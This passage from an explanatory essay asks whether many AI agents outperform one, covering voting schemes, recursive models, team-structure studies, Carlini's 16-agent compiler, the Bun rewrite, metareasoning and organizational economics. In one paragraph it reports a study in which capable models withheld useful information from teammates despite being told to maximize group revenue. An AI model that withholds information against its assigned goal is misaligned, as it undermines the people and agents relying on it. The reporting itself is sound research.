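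MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which sees the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results from it. Several agents answer independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

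pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. With voting and a required lead of k = 3, as in the experiment, the expected number falls to about 0.001. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. MAKER solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

Voting works here because the pieces are tiny. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves in a row with the same accuracy per move, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be fully correct, and it would take a very long time to get matching answers. The agents' errors also have to be independent. MAKER discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from agents whose reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

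The experiment shows that small errors need not ruin a long chain of separate workers, at least where each step has one right answer that agents can match exactly. It does little to show how to find the pieces, since every agent received the strategy in its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. They also report promising early results with agents that choose and vote on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers.

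Voting also doesn't protect against persuasive errors, because it works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. The method offers little parallelism, since only the votes on a single move can run at the same time. At one second per move, the solution would take 12 days no matter how many processors were used.

### Models that choose their own pieces

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model decide how to divide its task. The system stores a long input outside the model and at first gives the model only basic facts about the input, such as its length. The model writes small programs that look at parts of the input and send questions about them to other copies of itself or to a cheaper model. The copies must answer directly at recursion depth 1 but can divide their questions further at greater depths.

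One test asked for all pairs of entries in a document that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, so it is easy to miss some. GPT-5 by itself scored 0.1 out of 100, although the document fit within its input limit. When it could use programs but not call other models, it scored 43.9. With calls to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, it scored 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. The workers' lack of context evidently mattered little here, because the condition can be stated in a few words and each entry can be classified by itself.

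More levels don't always help. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 at depth 1 on a related test of counting and sorting entries, but only 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model often makes programming errors, and that its helpers make them too when given the same freedom. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with two other open models, reports similar trouble, including redundant calls, answers in the wrong format and a huge increase in running time.

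Another experiment helps show whether finding the pieces is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. In one of the runs, they gave it hints about how to divide the problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved.

| System | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
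| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, no hints | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The model did far better in chess and logic when it divided the problem itself than when it didn't divide it, but far worse in math and computer science. With hints about how to find the pieces in those two subjects, it could solve them, and it did better than without any division. This supports the objection that choosing the pieces is often harder than solving them, though it also suggests that models can be taught to choose them. Zhang and colleagues found that even an example from an unrelated task improved the model's first attempt at dividing a problem, and that this first attempt affected the final result. Newer models may need fewer hints to divide problems well.

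Models can also be trained to split problems this way. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model opens a separate context for a subproblem, sees only that context while it works, and returns only the answer. This is close to a worker in HCH, but the tasks in such experiments have answers that a program can check. Persuasive errors are most dangerous on open questions about policy or strategy, which have no such check.

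In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the calls to other models ran one after another, so their running times are weak evidence about speedup. A later system, described in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), lets the model send a list of questions all at once. This could make classifying thousands of separate entries much faster, but it would help less with the LongCoT problems.

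## Do many AI agents outperform one?

Many agents outperform one on work that divides into separate parts, if each part can be checked reliably. They often do worse than a single agent with the same budget when the steps must be done in order. Developers can start copies of a model within minutes, and the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four routes by which AI could become more capable than large human organizations.

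### Many tries at the same problem

The simplest way to use many agents is duplication, as with the ten programmers who hunted for the same fault. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. The attempts can all run at once, so 300 take about as long as one.

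Someone still has to find the right answer among the 300. Suppose a test accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and the test accepts those along with about 99 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right only about half the time, no matter how many attempts the agents make. If the test accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000, 99% of the accepted answers would be right. For a problem this hard, a better test can help more than extra agents.

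Repeated attempts can also help very different amounts at the same low average success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts on a set of problems may have a 1% chance on each problem, in which case 100 attempts per problem solve about 63% of the set. Or it may solve one problem in 50 half the time and have no chance on the rest, in which case 100 attempts per problem solve 2% of the set and further attempts add nothing.

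### Votes and shared mistakes

If no test can check the answers, copies of a model can vote. Suppose each of 101 copies has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. But the copies learned from the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, they all give the same answer to every question, and the vote is right 60% of the time, no better than one copy.

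Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose N copies each estimate a number, their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The error of their average then has a variance of

v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The average of M independent estimates has a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that the group is worth:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

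| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 100 copies are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies or even a million are equivalent to about two independent ones. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes.

### One long attempt or many short ones

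The same amount of computation can go into one long attempt or many short ones. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. An agent that never corrects its mistakes succeeds only 1.5% of the time. If a hundred such agents work in parallel, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds, but together they take 4,000 steps. A single agent that notices each mistake and repeats the step needs about 44 steps on average, so it finishes almost as soon as the hundred agents and does about a ninetieth of the work.

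That advantage depends on the agent noticing its mistakes. An agent that commits to a hopeless approach and never changes course will waste its whole budget, and in that case several fresh starts are better. But many short attempts can't replace one long chain of dependent steps.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent given more rounds of work with several agents that divided the rounds among themselves and never communicated. Across six kinds of task, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the separate agents 37.0%. However, a program simply joined the separate agents' outputs together, without testing them or taking a vote. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a budget lowers the success rate when nothing selects the best result, but it doesn't show that repeated attempts don't work.

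Other studies favor the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), cited in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), reported that single agents do better than multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, when both get equal numbers of thinking tokens. Smit and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that a debate between agents doesn't reliably beat one model that answers several times and takes the most common answer.

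### Five ways to organize the same agents

Agents can also divide a task instead of repeating it. Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, compared the single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents never communicate.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents send each other some messages.

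They tried all five arrangements with nine models on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Every arrangement used the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
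|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. In planning, independent teams lowered the rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

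The agents' logs help explain the extremes. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting, which was the only necessary job. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of rounds before it covered much.

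Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. But the table shows that decentralized teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where it already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time. In planning, the single agent has a high success rate and the steps must be done in order, so either could explain why teams do worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study.

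The statistical model behind these findings explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates in configurations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full version picks the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back configurations, but it can't reliably predict success rates on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

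Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams, whose orchestrator checks the results, amplify them 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents. Central checking did catch some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone forgot or overlooked something already established at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams.

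Tests of 13 mixed teams on the web research task gave little sign that combining different models reduces shared mistakes. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. With debate, they gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model.

The budget also limits what we can learn from the study about large teams. It averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, or several pages of text. A single agent took 7.2 turns, so it had about 670 tokens for each. Turns increase faster than the number of agents, and the study's fitted curve reaches 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn. No team could do much with that, however well organized, and a company with a big job would pay for more tokens.

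The teams and the single agents may not have used the same number of tokens. Centralized teams succeeded almost as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), yet the paper reports three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents. Both figures can be right only if the token budget was an upper limit and single agents often used less. In that case, the teams used more tokens and still did no better on average.

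### When no agent has all the facts

Developers often divide work among agents because one model can read only a limited amount at a time. SILO-BENCH, the benchmark that split data among groups of agents, tests this approach. Liu and colleagues ran 1,620 experiments with it, combining its 30 tasks with three open models, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents and three ways of communicating. The amount of data grew with the team, so each agent always held about the same amount.

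The tasks have three levels of difficulty, depending on which agents need to exchange data. In first-level tasks, such as finding the largest number in the data, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In second-level tasks, such as computing a running total across all the agents' shares of the data, agents mainly need results from their neighbors. In third-level tasks, such as sorting all the data into one list that every agent must report in full, any agent may need data from any other.

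These are the success rates of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models:

| Agents | One agent collects results | Neighbors exchange results | Everyone needs everyone's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

Across all tasks and team sizes, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. A single agent with all the data also did worse as the data grew. On the easiest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B alone succeeded 96.7% of the time with two agents' worth of data but only 20% with a hundred agents' worth. A team of 100 succeeded 10% of the time on the same tasks, so dividing the data lowered the success rate even when there was too much for one agent to handle well.

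Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but fail to combine the information they gather. The agents found sensible communication patterns by themselves. For example, when they looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62%, but its partial score, which gives credit for answers close to the truth, was 88%.

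But the logs only partly support this conclusion, because agents failed to gather the facts at least as often as they failed to combine them. In 37% of the runs the researchers classified, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. This was the most common failure. One member of a team of 100 contacted only 28 agents and answered 208 instead of 114. In 29% of runs, agents received all the data and still got the answer wrong, sometimes by a single unit. In 30%, they couldn't agree, and one team of 100 gave 12 different answers. Some runs failed in more than one of these ways.

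Large teams also communicated too little. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an agent in a team of two sent the other 2.8 messages on average, while an agent in a team of 100 sent each of the others only 0.14. Letting one agent lead didn't solve this, and on the hardest tasks it lowered the success rate because the leader received more data than it could handle.

Some agents also keep useful information to themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups where every member was told to maximize the group's revenue and helping carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models actively withheld information although they gained nothing by it. This weakens the hope that copies with a common goal will avoid the problems of firms, since telling the models to pursue one was not enough. Small rewards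 for sharing helped the models that withheld information, while explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of those that had simply handled the task badly.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two models working together on coding did worse than one alone.

### Is there a best number of agents?

Wu and colleagues looked for the best team size in software development. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. In nearly every task, the number of tokens used per agent fell until teams had about eight agents, then rose.

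The result doesn't mean that eight agents are best. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and tokens per agent doesn't account for the quality of the software or the time it took. A team could improve its score by adding an agent that did nothing, because the same tokens would be divided among more agents. The later rise in tokens per agent is more informative. It shows that each additional agent eventually adds more tokens than the average for the smaller team, as one would expect if coordination takes up a growing share of the work.

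As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose a "surgical team", in which a coordinator assigns specialized roles and handles most of the communication. Like a global workspace, this design needs far fewer connections than linking every agent to every other. They tested it on five web applications with an older Moonshot model.

| Comparison | Requirements met | Tokens | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
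| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 |
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 |
| Surgical team, second test | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 |

The surgical team did much better than MetaGPT, another system of specialized agents, but it also used four times as many tokens, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better organization. The comparison with Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues treat as a single agent, is more even because both used about the same number of tokens. The surgical team met slightly more of the requirements but took a third longer. One application accounts for most of that delay, but there was no sign of the time savings that usually justify a team.

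### A compiler written by 16 agents

These experiments mostly gave agents small tasks and small budgets. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents a much larger task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, about 29,000 times the average token budget in Kim's experiments, and the project cost just under $20,000.

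The team had no orchestrator, and the agents didn't send each other messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a fresh session began. The new session had no context from earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress.

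At first the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different one that failed. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program. This stopped working with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it is one huge program that either works or doesn't. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote each other's changes, so they did no better than a single agent.

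Carlini solved this using GCC, an established compiler. He wrote a program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were most of them, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them had exposed a bug, and an agent could narrow down the search by compiling more of them with GCC. Halving the selection each time makes it possible to find a single miscompiled file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. Each agent started with a different selection, so they could now find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled both files of a particular pair, so the agents later had to search for pairs as well.

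The agents now had separate problems to solve, even though the kernel was the same. A person had to find this division, which fits the earlier evidence that choosing the pieces can be harder than solving them. The method also required a working C compiler, and someone building a new kind of program would have nothing like GCC to compare it with.

The compiler's output runs more slowly than what GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. The agents never made one part needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs small enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini thinks the work had nearly reached the model's limits. But Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026).

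The choice of model mattered as well as the number of agents. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program.

### Moving Bun to another language

The rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, was even larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 doing much of the work. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

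According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner ran four groups of 16 agents, which translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Each change went through two separate reviews for faults before it was added. Sumner had ruled out slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so the agents didn't wait for the program to compile while they translated it. As a result, nothing compiled when they finished. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors, one section of the program at a time, in about 12 hours.

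Translation is easy to split among agents because the old code already defines what each part should do. An agent translating one file can look up how the other files behave without waiting for them to be translated. Bun also had a large set of tests written in TypeScript, a third language. Willison (2026) calls this crucial, because the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. The agents could therefore check their translation automatically.

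The compiler project depended on tests in the same way. Carlini says the program that checks the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise they will solve the wrong problem, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. With a test, an agent can find out whether its part is right without having to understand what all the others have done. The agents in SILO-BENCH had no such tests. They could also share files in some runs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with shared files (31.5%) than with messages sent to everyone (40.4%), so a shared folder is evidently not enough by itself.

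Neither project shows that many agents outperform one given the same number of tokens, because nobody ran a single agent for comparison. Both also had unusually clear goals, since C has a detailed definition and several existing compilers, and Bun already existed in another language. Agents may find it much harder to work separately on research or design problems, where nobody can write the tests in advance. The projects and the experiments also used different models, so some of the projects' success may come from more capable agents. None of the controlled comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026, so the 45% threshold and the losses in large teams may not apply to those models.

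### Time saved and tokens spent

A user may accept a less efficient team if it finishes sooner. Cost matters more as agents take on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the cost is growing as fast as the length of the tasks agents can complete.

The compiler project gives a rough idea of how much time a team of agents saves and how much more it costs. Sixteen agents working for two weeks put in up to 32 weeks of work. If half of that was wasted on duplicated fixes and merging changes, a single agent could have finished in 16 weeks for about $10,000, so the team saved 14 weeks for an extra $10,000. Many companies would pay that. If 90% was wasted, one agent would have needed 3.2 weeks and about $2,000, so the team saved little more than a week for an extra $18,000.

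Falling computing prices make wasted work easier to accept. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a project that costs $20,000 now would cost about $20 in five years. It is harder to save time by adding agents. The Bun port took 11 days, but its 64 agents spent only about two of them on the first translation, so even an unlimited number of agents at that stage would have saved no more than about two days.

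## Who divides the work and checks the results?

Somebody has to decide what each worker does next, when to stop and whether to trust the result. In the compiler project, Carlini did much of this himself by finding a way to divide up the Linux kernel and writing the tests. Making these decisions is called meta-level monitoring, or metareasoning, which means computation about computation. It takes time and effort, so an organization can do too much of it as well as too little.

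### What a computation is worth

Around 1990, the AI researchers Russell and Wefald worked out how to value a computation before doing it:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost

Suppose a company can choose option A, which is worth 10, or option B, which is worth 16 or 0 with equal odds. B is worth 8 on average, so the company would take A. An analyst can find out B's true value for a fee of 1. Half the time it is 16, and the company takes B. Otherwise it takes A. The company now gets 13 on average, 3 more than without the analyst, or 2 more after paying her.

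The analysis is valuable only because it may change the decision. If A were worth 17, the company would take A whatever the analyst found, and her work would be worth −1.

A second analyst who investigates B at the same time adds cost but no benefit, so the net gain falls from 2 to 1. She might be very useful on a different question, but to assign her well, a manager has to know what the first analyst is doing.

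A second opinion does have some value if analysts make mistakes. Suppose each analyst is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and costs 0.5. With one analyst, the company averages 10.9. If it hires both at once, it averages only 10.72. It does best, averaging 10.97, if it waits for the first opinion and asks for a second only when the first favors B. Working in parallel saves time here, but the company pays for some opinions it doesn't need.

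A manager also can't rank investigations by giving each a fixed score, because the value of each investigation depends on the alternatives. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a choice among three options. The first is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and the third has a known value. Investigating either uncertain option reveals its value but subtracts 0.2 from the final result. If the known value is 0, it is best to start by investigating the first option, but if it is 1, it is best to start with the second.

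### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. A careful planner would have to decide how long to spend working out that value, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. In HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves, every worker has this problem when choosing which questions to ask. Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied how to divide limited time between planning the reasoning and carrying it out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*.

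Planning can be hard even for someone who knows exactly what each computation will achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper that delivers in three cities. Each night it has a few hours of computing time to improve its truck routes, and it knows how much money any amount of that time would save in each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it does best to spend them all on the third city instead of dividing its time between the first two, which saves 4 units.

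Anyone can try all the possibilities for three cities, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete. It belongs to a large family of search problems for which no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a city saves no more than the previous one, because the newspaper can then spend each hour wherever it saves the most. Many real programs don't behave this way, because they need time to set up before they improve anything.

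The usual way to end the regress is to accept an imperfect method at some level. One simple rule, which Hay and colleagues trace to Russell and Wefald, is to do another computation only if it would be worthwhile as the last one. This rule tends to stop too early. Suppose the choice is between A, which is worth 10, and B, which is the sum of two parts, each worth 6 or 0 with equal odds. Investigating a part subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. If one part is worth 6, B is worth 9 on average, which is still less than A. A single investigation therefore can't change the decision, so the rule stops immediately. But investigating both parts has a one-in-four chance of showing that B is worth 12, which raises the average payoff by 0.5, while the investigations subtract at most 0.2.

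A program can also learn from experience which computations tend to be useful. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats metareasoning as a game in which the moves are computations, each with a penalty, and the position is the program's current estimates. A program can practice this game in advance and then choose computations quickly when working on a real problem.

People also set a deadline or a budget. A result from Hay and colleagues can help with this. They prove that the best policy makes, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, perfect information about B was worth 3 to the company, so if each computation costs 1, the company should make at most three on average. In an individual case, though, it can be right to continue for much longer.

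### Hierarchies that add numbers

A firm avoids planning every task from scratch by setting up a permanent hierarchy. In 1993 the economist Roy Radner modeled the staff of an organization as processors that add numbers. Suppose there are N sales figures and P people, and each person can add one number to a running total per round. Everyone first adds up an equal share of the figures. They then combine their totals in pairs until one is left, as in the earlier example with 16 numbers. The number of rounds is

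N/P + log₂ P

For 1,024 figures, this gives:

| People | Rounds | Share of staff time spent adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 32 | 37 | 89% |
| 128 | 15 | 60% |
| 512 | 11 | 27% |

Going from 32 people to 512 cuts the time by about 70% but leaves most of them idle most of the time. If new figures keep arriving, the idle people can start on those.

The time a job takes depends on the hierarchy's shape as well as its size. If 32 workers all reported to one boss, she would need 32 rounds to add their totals after they had finished, so the job would take 64 rounds instead of 37. In Radner's version, one of the workers produces the final total. She adds her own share of the figures and then receives only five reports, which cover the figures of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 people.

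Addition suits a hierarchy unusually well because a subtotal is short and contains everything the next person needs. Most reports leave something out, as the figure for the wattage of the town's streetlights did.

Hierarchies can also save on expertise, as in Luis Garicano's model (2000). Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 questions a day and its staff can answer 900 of them after a short course. Training everyone to answer the other 100 would be expensive, so the staff pass these on to specialists. If a specialist can answer 20 a day, five are enough. When communication gets cheaper, the help desk should send more questions to specialists and train its staff less, but when learning gets cheaper, it should let the staff answer more themselves.

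This arrangement works only if the staff recognize the questions they can't answer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. An agent that confidently gives a wrong answer doesn't pass the question on, so the specialist has no chance to correct it.

### Knowledge that is hard to send upward

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can collect all the facts a central planner would need. A shopkeeper knows about surplus stock, and a shipper knows which trucks are running half empty. Many such facts are out of date before they reach a planner, and some are hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that the people who know these facts firsthand should make the decisions.

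These people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices give them most of what they need. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Few of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. A price is a very short message, so prices can coordinate a huge number of people with little communication.

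But prices help only with what they reflect. A factory that can pollute a river for free has no financial reason to stop. And two engineering teams can't learn from the price of a component whether their designs will fit together, though making them fit is often the harder part of dividing a project.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI could undermine Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more information than a human manager. A shopkeeper once knew more about customers' tastes than a distant executive, but Walmart's headquarters can now analyze detailed sales data from its stores.

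Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafes. Whoever owns the equipment has a stronger reason to put effort into the business. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's extra effort yields more when headquarters directs both cafes' equipment together. Let α be the share of the ordinary yield that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Then central ownership is better whenever

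λ > 1 + 3α

In the model, if a manager could achieve 20% alone, central ownership is better when joint direction raises the yield of effort by more than 60%. It may also be better with a smaller increase, because this threshold leaves out headquarters' stronger incentives. But local ownership is always better if the manager's local knowledge can't be transferred and the equipment is useless without it. AI that captures this knowledge removes that obstacle to central ownership.

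The model assumes that the two managers can't work together without headquarters, which rules out one way for independent owners to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that centralization can weaken people's incentives to develop their skills. A cafe manager who doesn't own the ovens has less reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, so the AI may have less knowledge to record. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and finds the early evidence largely consistent with this. Much of that evidence is about older information technology, so it only weakly supports a claim about advanced AI.

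### Planning for agents that see different things

Hayek's problem also has a mathematical counterpart, which an early paper by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman illustrates with two robots pushing a box. Each robot has its own sensors, and every message between them takes time away from pushing. Someone has to plan in advance what each robot will do after anything it might observe.

In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this is much harder than planning for one robot. The table compares their result with older results for a single agent, and with what *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves about agents that can share observations without penalty.

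| Situation | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete |
| One agent that sees only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |
| Agents that share observations for free and together see everything | P-complete |
| Agents that share observations for free but together see only part | PSPACE-complete |

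PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no method can always solve the team's problem in polynomial time. Most theorists also expect the worst cases to take more than exponential time. These results apply when the plan has fewer steps than there are possible situations.

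Planning for two robots is harder than planning for one because the robots' choices depend on each other. A robot that makes one of two observations at each step can see 1,024 different sequences in ten steps. With one robot, a planner can consider each sequence separately, because the right action after one sequence doesn't depend on what the robot would have done after another. With two, the right action for each robot depends on what the other would do after every sequence it might have seen, so the planner has to choose all the actions together.

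The proof makes this precise with a puzzle. The planner gets a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbors, and the size of an enormous square grid. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. They lose points if the squares are neighbors and the tiles break the rules, or if they name different tiles for the same square. They are sure to lose no points only if both have memorized the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. If one agent saw both squares, it would only need to find two tiles that fit.

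Separate observations make planning this hard even if the agents together see everything. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* explains why messages help when sending them carries no penalty. The agents can share everything they see without making the best plan worse, because they can ignore what they don't need. A planner can then treat the team as a single agent. If messages carry a penalty, however, the general problem is NEXP-complete again.

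Even when agents can communicate without limit, planning for a large team is harder than the table suggests. Ten agents with ten possible actions each have ten billion joint actions, and the theorems measure difficulty relative to the size of a description that lists the effects of every one. But these results all concern finding the best plan in the worst case. Planning may be much easier if the team only needs a good enough plan, or if its members rarely affect each other.

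### Delegation between machines

Programmers can also let machines decide among themselves who does what. In Smith's contract net (1980), as Tomašev and colleagues describe it, an agent announces a task, other agents submit bids based on their abilities, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. Somewhat like a price, a bid is a short message based on information that only the bidder may have, such as its current workload, so no agent needs a complete picture of the network.

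Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that such systems match workers to tasks but don't settle who is responsible if something goes wrong. Their own framework asks the delegator to assess a task before handing it over, including whether the result can be checked easily, whether the effects can be undone, and whether the worker needs private information. Sending an email needs closer supervision than drafting one because it is harder to undo. For short, routine tasks, negotiating and checking can take more effort than the task is worth, so the delegator should do them directly.

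Delegation gets harder to supervise when agents hire other agents. If agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the job, A may have no contract with C and no way to watch it. Under the framework, B monitors C and sends A a signed report, while A checks only whether B monitors competently. B also gives C no more access than its part requires. But a misunderstanding can still pass from agent to agent if each follows its instructions without asking questions. If each handover preserves the original intent 95% of the time, five handovers preserve it only 77% of the time.

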